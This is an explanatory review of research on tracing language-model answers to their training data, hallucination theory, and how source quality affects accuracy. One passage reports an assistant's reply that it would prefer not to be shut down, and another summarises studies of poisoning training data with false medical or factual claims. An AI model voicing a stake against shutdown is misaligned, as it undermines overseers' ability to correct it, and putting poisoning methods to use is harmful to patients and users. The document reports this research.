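In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues at Google (2024) made the estimates efficient enough to search a whole training set. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of 365 million web passages. Their method, TrackStar, computes each passage's gradient once, scales down the parts that are usually large, and compresses the result to 65,536 numbers. It also scales every compressed gradient to the same length, because long and irrelevant passages otherwise dominated the rankings. The stored gradients take up 87 terabytes. For a new question, TrackStar computes one more gradient and compares it with the stored ones.

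The researchers tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, phrased as unfinished sentences such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They compared it with BM25 and Gecko, two search methods that don't use the model. BM25 is a standard keyword search that favours passages containing the rarer words in the query, while Gecko compares texts by meaning. In the main comparison, the researchers used all three methods to search for sources of the correct answer, even where the model would have given a different one.

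Chang and colleagues measured how well a method found supporting passages using the mean reciprocal rank. This is 1 divided by the rank of the first passage that states a fact, averaged over all the facts. If the first supporting passage comes first for one fact, fourth for another and nowhere for a third, the score is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3, or about 0.42. Another model decided whether each passage supported the fact. People checked a sample of its decisions and found that 13 per cent of the passages it had marked as supporting did not support the fact, while 11 per cent of the others did.

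Second, they measured influence, using what they call a tail-patch score. They took the finished model, trained it for one more step on a single passage, and recorded how much the probability of the answer changed. If the probability of "USA" rose from 40 to 42 per cent, the passage scored 2 percentage points. They averaged the scores of the ten highest-ranked passages for each fact.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average gain in the answer's probability |
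|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 keyword search | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Gecko search by meaning | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but training on the passages TrackStar chose raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much. Better keyword search would probably not close this gap. In a smaller test using 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, the researchers already knew which sentences stated each fact. Training on those sentences raised the answer's probability by 0.52 percentage points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

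The second measure does favour TrackStar somewhat, because it tests almost exactly what TrackStar estimates, which is the effect of taking one small step along a passage's gradient from the finished model. If a passage taught the model a fact early in training, one more step on that passage might have no effect, because the model has nothing left to learn from it.

### What the top-ranked passages contained

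The model correctly answered that the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in Germany. The passage TrackStar ranked first was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra that mentioned neither Munich nor Germany. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, so passages saying this had almost no gradient left by the end.

Other influential passages share a pattern with the answer. For the statement that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage stated that Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. For the native language of the Dutch writer Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage was a family history that gave Amsterdam as his birthplace but did not mention his language.

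The model also correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top two passages were about a California professor whose first name is Alemayehu and a song by Alemayehu Eshete. Chang and colleagues think that in such cases the model may have learned nothing about the person and guess from the name. These passages might reasonably make a reader less confident in the answer, but the passage about the Amsterdam orchestra looks just as irrelevant, and the model had presumably learned very well where Munich is. So when the top passage is irrelevant, the list alone doesn't show whether the model guessed or had learned the fact thoroughly.

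Tracing was more helpful with some answers that had been marked wrong. Asked which country Victoria Park is in, the model answered the United Kingdom, but the test's answer was Australia. Both countries have a Victoria Park, so the model's answer was defensible, and the top passage, about the Victoria Park in London's East End, shows a reader which park the answer refers to. The model also called Ricky Gervais an actor when the test's answer was "comedian", and he is both. Of the 1,592 answers marked wrong, 28.5 per cent had a supporting passage among TrackStar's top ten, and many of these were acceptable alternatives. For most of the others, the passages matched only part of the question, as though the model had guessed from fragments.

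Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that the influential passages TrackStar identified stated the fact more often for larger models and for models later in training. Even for the largest model, influential passages still differed considerably from supporting ones. Word order may explain part of the difference. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had much influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" fully supports completing "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", but it may have had little influence on that answer because "Canberra" comes first.

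### Answers that models work out

The documents that most influenced mathematical answers usually showed a method instead of the answer. Ruis and colleagues found that a document that influenced the answer to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence answers to other slope questions, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly depended on separate sets of documents, so a page that helped answer a question about the height of Everest had no particular connection with a question about the opening date of a library.

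Each document also had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. For the 20 slope questions, documents showing how to calculate a slope appeared among the 100 most influential for 16 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. Many of these documents were computer code. Wikipedia and trivia sites were prominent for the factual questions. Sometimes the supporting document was in Spanish or Portuguese although the question was in English, so a search for English phrases would have missed it.

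The researchers considered whether the models instead retrieve mathematical answers from rare documents that happened not to be in the sample. They think this is unlikely, because the sample contained answers to many of the steps, and the documents containing them did not rank highly. If they are right, a list of contributing documents would do little to help a reader decide whether to believe a calculated answer. The list might show that the model had learned a sound method, but not that it had applied the method correctly this time, and redoing the calculation would be quicker.

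A training document can also influence a reply by sharing its theme. Grosse and colleagues traced an assistant's reply that it would prefer not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as a news report that a government had "no right to continue existing". For a model with 52 billion, one was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal asks its crew why they have to leave. No document supports a reply like this the way a fact sheet supports a claim about the moon's diameter.

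### Tests with known sources

Researchers can judge a tracing method properly only if they know where the model learned something, and several experiments in 2026 were designed so that they would know. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia twice, once on all the text and once without the sentences related to certain facts. For the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, they removed every sentence that named both. They also removed sentences that named only one, unless that name was very common.

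This had surprisingly little effect. Of the 3,221 facts for which Wikipedia had at least ten sentences naming both things, the first model got 20.5 per cent right and the second only 3.2 percentage points fewer. The second model also got some facts right that the first got wrong. With Warsaw gone, for example, it could give Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

For the 261 facts that only the first model knew, the researchers checked whether influence functions could find the missing sentences. Even with the best method, at most 26 per cent of the top ten sentences named both things in the fact. With a method closely related to EK-FAC, 66 per cent of the top sentences named only one, and some were as uninformative as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Some of these may have contributed, since the second model had lost many such sentences too, and a model is more likely to guess a city that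 appears often in its training data. The models were small, and the researchers trained each only once, so chance may have affected the figures.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that the estimates fail on well-learned facts partly because many documents teach the same fact. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as the output of a made-up function, so that only the documents they wrote could have taught it the answers. When one document taught each fact, TRAK, an established method, ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, fewer than 10 per cent of the right ones were among its top 50. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the question made both methods worse. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive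 names.

The difficulty comes from the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the gradient of the usual loss is:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds

Another measure of error is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). When the model gives the right token a probability of 99 per cent, the gradient of the usual measure is only a hundredth of the gradient of this one. Under the usual measure, the words that state a well-learned fact therefore add almost nothing to a document's score, and most of the score comes from the surrounding words, which the model predicts less confidently. This may be why the passage about the Amsterdam orchestra came first.

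Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds gradient and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Across six methods, these changes raised the share of the right documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. They also tested the changes on real facts by removing the top-ranked documents, retraining the model and measuring how far its accuracy fell. The fall grew from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK with the new gradient, and from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC with both changes. This is good evidence that the documents had contributed to the model's answers, although the models had learned the facts in fine-tuning rather than from the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

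*DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) made the sources harder to recognise. The researchers gave nine models further training on 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles and variants of them, then asked short questions about the articles. The variants included "anti-documents", which kept an article's topic, names and much of its wording but deleted or changed the facts that answered the questions. A method that looked only for similar text would easily mistake an anti-document for the source. The researchers also disguised the questions, for example by wrapping them in a role-play or asking them indirectly.

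They then trained a separate program to match answers with their sources, using anti-documents as examples of what to reject, and tested it on articles it had not been trained on. It put a correct source in the top ten for 52.2 per cent of the answers, compared with 37.3 per cent for the best of eleven search methods. The comparison favoured the search methods, because the researchers chose the best one separately for each model and type of question. The program achieved 77.2 per cent on plainly worded questions, compared with 55.7 per cent for search, but only 17.7 per cent on indirect questions, compared with 12.0 per cent. It chose from a few thousand articles and their variants, whereas a search of real training data has to cover billions of documents. Li and colleagues also warn that a high rank is evidence of support, not "a definitive causal claim" about how the model was trained.

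In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start with a sentence that a model has written. They train one copy of the model for ten small steps to make the sentence more likely, and train another copy to make it less likely. The training passages whose loss differs most between the two copies count as the most influential. The method assumes that training on the sentence affects the loss on a passage about as much as training on the passage would affect the loss on the sentence. This is true of the formula for influence functions, which gives the same result if the sentence and the passage are swapped.

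Berdoz and colleagues tested this on small models trained on Wikipedia abstracts. Training for one step on the ten passages that their method ranked highest changed the sentence's probability by 77.7 per cent on average. The figure was 57.0 per cent for keyword search, 8.9 for TrackStar and 8.8 for passages chosen at random. Chang and colleagues, however, had found that TrackStar's passages affected the model more than those from keyword search. Berdoz and colleagues used much smaller models and left out one of TrackStar's corrections. They also counted changes in either direction, so a passage that made the sentence *less* probable could score highly, although it would not be a contributing document. In their retraining test, removing the passages chosen by their method raised the loss more than removing those chosen by the others. But they ran this test for only four sentences, so it is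 still unclear which method is best.

### Searching for the same words

A much faster approach searches the training data for the answer's own wording, without using gradients. OLMoTrace searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train an Olmo model this way, taking about four and a half seconds for an answer of typical length.

The program is fast because Liu and colleagues sort the text in advance. They list every position in the training data, ordered alphabetically by the text that follows it. For each word of the answer, the program looks up where the text from that word onward would fall in the list. The longest match must be next to that place, just as the words that share the most opening letters with a misspelled word are next to where it would appear in a dictionary. The program finds the place by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions.

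Most of the matches are common phrases not worth tracing. To filter them out, the program multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the smallest products, which are long or unusual phrases. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and uses keyword search to put the most relevant first. In an early version, a human judge gave the first document an average relevance score of 1.90 out of 3.

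Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer or supports it. A web page that said "It is a myth that" followed by the answer's exact words would match the answer while contradicting it. The search also misses any document that states the same fact in other words.

Even an exact match can be hard to interpret. In one example, an Olmo model solved a competition problem that involved choosing 4 things out of 10, and a line of its working, ending in 210, appeared word for word in its training data. The model may have repeated the line from memory, or it may have learned the method from many such problems and arrived at the same line because there are few ways to write it. The match still gives the user a page to read, often with a link to the original website, and the user can then ask who wrote it and why. Such matches make an answer more likely to be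 true only if true answers have them more often than false ones do.

### What attribution is useful for

Some researchers now see tracing mainly as a tool for developers. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should use it to learn which properties make training text useful, and then choose better text for later models. They report no new experiments, and say their position fails if simpler ways of choosing text work as well for the same total cost.

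Knowing that a document contributed to an answer does not show what about the document mattered, and a plausible explanation may be wrong. It also does not show that similar text would help again, since the model may have nothing more to learn from it.

Coalson and colleagues traced a small model's toxic language to its training data. Removing the 10 per cent of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. The scores partly reflected ordinary words such as "the" and odd tokens in harmless text. When they instead discouraged the model from learning small clusters of suspect tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level.

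The questions that Matlin and colleagues distinguish do not include whether an answer is true. If a document can score highly because of its function words, its author's reputation may have nothing to do with the answer. An article from a respected medical journal would look reassuring at the top of the list even if it had contributed only a turn of phrase.

### Who can trace an answer

To calculate influence, a researcher needs both the model's weights and its training documents. Grosse and colleagues had access to Anthropic's models and data, and Ruis and colleagues to those of the AI company Cohere. Chang and colleagues trained their own model on public text. OLMoTrace could work for any model, but whoever runs it needs the full training data, which the leading developers don't release. Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini therefore can't trace an answer in any of these ways. If a company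 publishes a model's weights but not its data, researchers can calculate an answer's gradient but have to guess which training documents to compare it with. Anyone can still search the web for supporting documents, since that doesn't require access to the model.

Since 2 August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a "common minimal baseline" for what the summary must contain. Providers list the large public datasets they used. For text collected from websites, they name the crawlers (the programs that collected it), give the period of collection and describe the content, as the Commission's *General FAQ*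 explains.

They also have to list the domain names, such as bbc.co.uk, from which they took the most content. PYMNTS, a news site on payments and technology, reports that the list must cover the top 10 per cent of domains. The law firm Pinsent Masons says smaller companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. It adds that private datasets obtained from third parties without a commercial licence from the rights holders need to be named only if they are already publicly known. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported uncertainty over whether companies should work out the top 10 per cent separately for text, images and other types of content or for all of them together.

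California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind their generative AI systems, including their sources or owners, their approximate size, when the data was collected, and whether they include copyrighted or personal information. These summaries can contain little detail. OpenAI's, for example, names only broad kinds of source.

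Both laws concern collections of documents, and neither requires a developer to identify individual documents or say which ones contributed to an answer. Even a domain name is little help in judging a particular claim, because a newspaper's website contains news reports, opinion columns, horoscopes and corrections. The European list is also least informative about obscure subjects, where a reader most needs help. For example, the only good biography of a nineteenth-century surgeon may be on a local history society's website, which is probably too small to be listed.

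The collection dates are more useful because they can show that a model's training text is too old to include a recent discovery, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

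## Does finding a claim in the training data predict that it is true?

Suppose a model gives 1812 as the birth year of a little-known surgeon. Someone with access to its training data could count the documents that mention the surgeon, check whether any of them gives 1812, and see whether that document is a biographical dictionary or a forum post. People easily confuse these checks, but they can support different conclusions. Many documents might mention the surgeon without giving the right year, and a year that does appear in the data may be wrong.

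### Rare topics

Models make more mistakes about topics that are rare in their training data. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used software to count the pretraining documents that named the same people, places or things as a factual question and its correct answer. The more such documents there were, the more likely a model was to answer correctly. Larger models did better on rare topics, but the researchers estimated that the models of the time would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to reach competitive accuracy on questions with few relevant documents. Letting a model look up documents made it less dependent on relevant training data.

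A reader can't use this count to check a doubtful answer, because it requires knowing the correct answer. They can count the documents that mention the surgeon, but they could probably guess that there are few without searching the training data.

Names that often appear together can also mislead a model. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) give the example "Barack Obama was born in". A model might answer "Chicago" because that city often appears near his name, ignoring the word "born". They found evidence of this error in 32 early language models, even for facts stated in the training text. If a model has never seen the fact, such a guess can be sensible. Someone who knows only that Enrico Fermi had an Italian name might reasonably, and correctly, guess that he was born in Rome.

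### Facts that appear only once

There is also a mathematical reason to expect errors about rare facts. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that, under certain conditions, the rate at which a model hallucinates, or makes plausible false statements, is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. The result applies to base models, which have only been through pretraining, and to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. It doesn't cover facts such as whether 572 is less than 120,523, because a model can learn the rule.

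The proof relies on an estimate devised by Alan Turing. Suppose ten statements in the training text give someone's birthday. Five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two are about two people who each appear only once. Those two make up 20 per cent of the statements, so Turing's estimate is that the next such statement has a 20 per cent chance of being about someone new. A base model learns to produce statements in the same proportions as its training text. About 20 per cent of the birthdays it writes should therefore belong to people whose birthdays it has never seen, and nearly all of those dates will be wrong.

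Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, they expect a base model to get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong. The full bound, which holds with at least 99 per cent probability, is:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

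W is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text. A birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, so the second term is about 0.005. With 100 million examples, the third term is about 0.015. If miscalibration is zero and 20 per cent of facts appear only once in the training data, the error rate must be at least 18 per cent.

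Kalai and colleagues derive this by comparing writing a true statement with recognising one. They consider a test in which a model must tell true statements from random errors, with equal numbers of each, and show that a base model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate on this test. If a birthday never appeared in training, the model can only guess whether a proposed date is right, so it gets about half the answers wrong on the test and will nearly always write a wrong date.

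The bound uses the facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. A model may still correctly remember a birthday from a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no false statements, in which case finding an answer to the question there would prove it correct. The theorem therefore explains errors about facts that are missing from the data, but it can't show how strongly finding an answer in real web text, which contains many errors, suggests that the answer is true.

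The bound also doesn't apply to every chatbot. A program that answered from a fixed database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would make no such errors, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. Training after pretraining can move a model toward this behavior. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to train models this way, because nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance.

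Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship in very simple models that choose each word based only on the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50 per cent. The share of false statements did not reach 100 per cent partly because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. They also fine-tuned larger models on invented biographies.

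Repeating as little as 5 per cent of the training examples cut false statements by up to 40 per cent. The repetitions made the model favour statements it had learned well over ones it would otherwise have made up, though they added no information about the world.

Kalai and Vempala assume that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. This assumption works for birthdays, but in science the known facts make some unseen statements much more plausible than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a "frontier" of statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If the frontier statements a model produces have a 25 per cent chance of being true on average, it will make one discovery for every three errors. The researchers trained models to propose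 chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then tested them on results that came after the models' training. Models made more correct predictions when their training sets contained more facts that appeared only once.

If a model states a birthday that is missing from its training data, it has probably guessed it. But a formula may be correct even if it is missing from the data, as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was.

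### Counting phrases in the training text

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested whether phrase counts help identify wrong answers. They used two RedPajama-INCITE models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, because the training text is public. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of it with a sorted list like the one OLMoTrace uses, leaving out the books for copyright reasons.

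The models answered questions from three sets. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain general-knowledge questions, which the models had to answer from memory. CoQA contains questions about supplied passages, and most answers are short phrases copied from the passage.

One question was which two authors were responsible for the *Communist Manifesto*, published on 21 February 1848. The researchers split each question into overlapping runs of one to five tokens, such as "for the Communist", and averaged how often the runs appeared in the training text. They also counted key phrases that GPT-4o picked out, such as "authors of Communist Manifesto". For each answer, they counted its one- and two-token runs and how often the whole answer appeared. In another version, they used the counts to calculate how predictable each sequence of words was.

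They scored each signal by its AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.0. On the general-knowledge questions, counts of the question's phrases in the training text scored about 0.6, meaning the model was slightly more likely to be right when those phrases were common. The average probability the model gave the tokens of its own answer was a better signal on all three question sets.

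Answer counts were harder to interpret. Very frequent answers were often wrong, because many were stock phrases or repeated patterns. Below a certain frequency, answers tended to be the names of real people and things, and the more frequent ones were more often right. Trusting an answer more because it appears more often would therefore mislead readers about the most common answers.

CoQA was an exception. Phrase counts from the question did not help predict whether an answer was right, but the frequency of the answer itself was strongly related to whether it was right. This relationship was much weaker when the researchers accepted answers that only partly matched the expected wording, so common phrases may simply have been more likely to match that wording exactly.

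Zhang and colleagues then trained small programs to sort right answers from wrong ones. They used equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for the larger model with a simple decision tree, which sorts answers by a short series of yes-or-no tests:

| Question set | Using the model's probability alone | Adding phrase counts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
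| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The large gain on NQ-Open is less impressive than it looks. A single cut-off on the model's probability was more accurate than the tree, at 64.2 per cent, though its accuracy varied widely between runs (standard deviation 12.6 percentage points). Part of the gain came from catching replies in which the model repeated the label that introduces a question instead of answering, which a reader would notice without consulting the training data. When the researchers replaced the raw counts with their measure of predictability, the tree's accuracy on NQ-Open was only 55.2 per cent.

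Phrase counts, like OLMoTrace, miss paraphrases. In the NQ-Open questions, 44 per cent of the five-token runs never appeared in the training text. Many of the missing phrases were ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". The models were small and old even when the study came out, and larger models with more training may behave differently.

### The model's own confidence

The table converts these results into likelihood ratios and applies them to a reader who starts out 80 per cent confident in an answer to a general-knowledge question. The calculations assume that the phrase counts of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that the sorting programs are equally accurate on right and wrong answers. The last four rows use the TriviaQA results.

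| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The question's phrases are more common than average | 1.3 | 84% |
| The question's phrases are rarer than average | 0.75 | 75% |
| The model's probability suggests the answer is right | 3.4 | 93% |
| The model's probability suggests the answer is wrong | 0.29 | 54% |
| Probability and phrase counts together suggest it is right | 3.6 | 93% |
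| Probability and phrase counts together suggest it is wrong | 0.28 | 53% |

Phrase counts barely improve a prediction of whether a claim is true once the reader knows the probability the model gave it. Training on a common fact tends to raise the probability the model gives to the right answer, so the two signals partly measure the same thing.

Most chatbots don't show these probabilities, but a user can ask the model whether a statement is true. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?*, Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) had models write true sentences, change one key phrase to make each sentence false, then judge both versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9 per cent of its false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2 per cent when it reasoned step by step first. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 caught 68.5 per cent with reasoning. These are older models, and a sentence falsified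 on request may be easier or harder to catch than a spontaneous mistake.

GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80 per cent of false sentences about geography and companies, but fewer than 40 per cent of those about people and entertainment. It also did better on subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more visitors (a correlation of 0.57). Asking a model to check itself therefore tends to help least with obscure subjects, where it is most likely to be wrong.

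### False statements in the training text

A model can also be confidently wrong because its training text was wrong. Finding the claim in that text would then be no reason to believe it. Chang and colleagues found supporting passages even for some answers marked wrong.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied what happens when training repeatedly exposes a model to a false version of a fact it has already learned. They chose 52 facts and wrote a plausible false version of each, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck. They phrased both versions in many ways, imitating news reports, encyclopedia entries, academic text, forum discussions and social media posts. They then further trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on this text alone, varying the share of false statements.

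| Share of training statements that were false | Answers that matched the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | Over 55%, and up to about 64% |

The share of unclear answers stayed mostly between 25 and 35 per cent, so the false statements mainly replaced right answers with wrong ones. The change was often sudden. When all the statements were false, a shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps (roughly 100,000 tokens). Concrete, well-known facts were more vulnerable than specialised ones, so earlier exposure to a fact did not protect it.

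In the mixed training sets, a search would find documents supporting both "puck" and "ball". Finding a supporting document would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it would not help a reader tell which answer is true. Comparing the number of documents supporting each answer would help when 10 per cent of the statements were false, but would favour the wrong answer when 90 per cent were. On the real web, the reader would also have to allow for copied documents.

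These percentages describe text about 52 facts, and false statements on one subject would usually be a far smaller share of a whole training set. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to PSNet's 2025 summary, even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. A small share of the whole dataset may still be a large share of its text on one treatment. The researchers also developed an algorithm that checks a model's statements against medical relationships stored in a database. It checks the statements directly, so it works even if nobody knows which document caused an error.

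### Whether the kind of source matters

A reader might reasonably expect a claim found in an encyclopedia to be more reliable than one found only in a forum post. Developers make a similar judgement when they use quality filters, programs that choose web pages for the training data. A filter's score would be a convenient clue to a page's accuracy if more accurate pages got better scores.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested whether a copy of the filter for the training data of OpenAI's GPT-3 scores reliable news higher than unreliable news. The filter learns to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages by the words they contain. They gave it about 9,900 articles from news outlets rated as factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable. The two groups' scores were similar, and the difference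 was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). With this many articles, a gap of little more than 2 percentage points in the share scoring above some level would have been significant. However, the ratings applied to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish an accurate article.

The filter was much more sensitive to subject and style. Among opinion pieces in school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Articles that used "I" or "you" scored lower. Among books, fan fiction scored higher than poetry and plays that had won Pulitzer Prizes.

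Newer filters use different examples and ratings. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens selected from 15 trillion. A language model rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and the developers trained a filter to imitate its ratings. Models trained on the selected pages did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning, which is good evidence that the pages are useful for training. But a page can explain photosynthesis clearly and still give the wrong date for its discovery. The filter in *DataComp-LM* (2024) is closer to GPT-3's and learns to tell chosen reference texts from ordinary web pages.

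Style can still affect which pages these filters admit. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) rewrote documents in the style of Wikipedia, and the FineWeb-Edu filter reversed its decision on about 7 per cent of them, admitting pages it would otherwise have rejected. The experiment did not measure the pages' accuracy, but restyling a page gives no reason to think its claims are truer.

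To find out whether the kind of source predicts accuracy, researchers would have to group a model's answers by the sources that contain them and compare how often each group is right. Zhang and colleagues had some of the necessary data. For example, they knew that "for the Communist" appeared 934 times in Wikipedia and 11,457 times in web pages collected in 2020. But they added up the counts from all the collections before testing them, so their results can't show whether a match in Wikipedia is better evidence than a match elsewhere.

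Even a large difference between the groups could be misleading. Suppose a model is right about 95 per cent of well-known subjects and 55 per cent of obscure ones, wherever its answers appear. These invented figures show what could happen if Wikipedia mostly covered the well-known subjects:

| Where the answer appears | Well-known subjects | Obscure subjects | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
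| Wikipedia | 76 right out of 80 | 11 right out of 20 | 87% |
| Forums only | 19 right out of 20 | 44 right out of 80 | 63% |

If a reader already knows whether a subject is obscure, finding the answer in Wikipedia doesn't help them judge whether it is true, even though answers found there look much more reliable. A fair test would compare answers about equally well-known subjects, preferably ones the model gave with equal confidence.

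### Training on verified text

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports experiments in which fine-tuning on verified text often worked no better than fine-tuning on text that contains mistakes. This suggests that the accuracy of the training text doesn't reliably carry over to a model's answers. The researchers fine-tuned three models with about 7 billion parameters each to write biographies, summaries of books and films, and definitions of medical terms. Some of the training text came from Wikipedia, which they treated as correct, and the models themselves wrote the rest.

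The researchers split the model-written text into single claims and removed doubtful ones in two ways. One method kept only claims that the relevant Wikipedia article supported. The other used a probe, a small program that estimates from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They also applied the probe to the Wikipedia text, where it removed claims that were probably true but unfamiliar to the model. For biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct, the results were:

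| Text used for fine-tuning | Claims supported by Wikipedia in new biographies |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia text, filtered by the probe | 66.9% |
| The model's own text, filtered against Wikipedia | 69.5% |
| The model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% |

Fine-tuning on the model's own text, filtered by the probe, gave the best result for all three models and all three subjects, although that text contained more errors than text filtered against Wikipedia. For one model, fine-tuning on Wikipedia plot summaries lowered the share of supported claims from 47.4 to 25.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that a model trained to state facts it doesn't know learns to invent claims about unfamiliar subjects. Filtering with the probe generally helped most with people and subjects that appeared least often in a large sample of web text.

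A developer's assurance that it fine-tuned a model on verified text is therefore weak evidence that the model's answers are accurate. The best method also cut Mistral's biographies from about 63 claims to fewer than 11, and the model declined to write 29 per cent of them, up from 1 per cent. Wikipedia may omit some true claims, which would then count as errors. The probe still needed verified text, because the researchers had trained it on claims they had checked against Wikipedia.

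## Do models learn which of their sources to believe?

A person who reads in a novel that Napoleon won at Waterloo doesn't believe it. If training taught language models to discount claims from such sources too, there would be little reason to worry when a novel or a spoof news site contributed to an output. If it doesn't, a model can learn a claim from a page but not the warning that came with it.

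Developers usually strip out labels such as web addresses before training, but the kind of source is often clear from the text itself. A retracted scientific paper may open with a retraction notice, and a novel is recognizable from its style. Historians use genre to decide how to interpret a statement, and a model could in principle learn to do the same.

### Learning to rely on a tag

An early experiment gave some reason to hope that models can learn which sources to believe. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used random strings of characters as signs of reliability, so that the model could not know in advance what they meant. They replaced each name in a set of facts about 4,000 famous people with a random alias. They then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers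 about the aliases, such as what "xyz" did (she was a queen).

The training text also included definitions made up of a tag, an alias and a name, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, while those with another tag never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might pair an alias with Socrates when every answer about that alias was wrong for Socrates.

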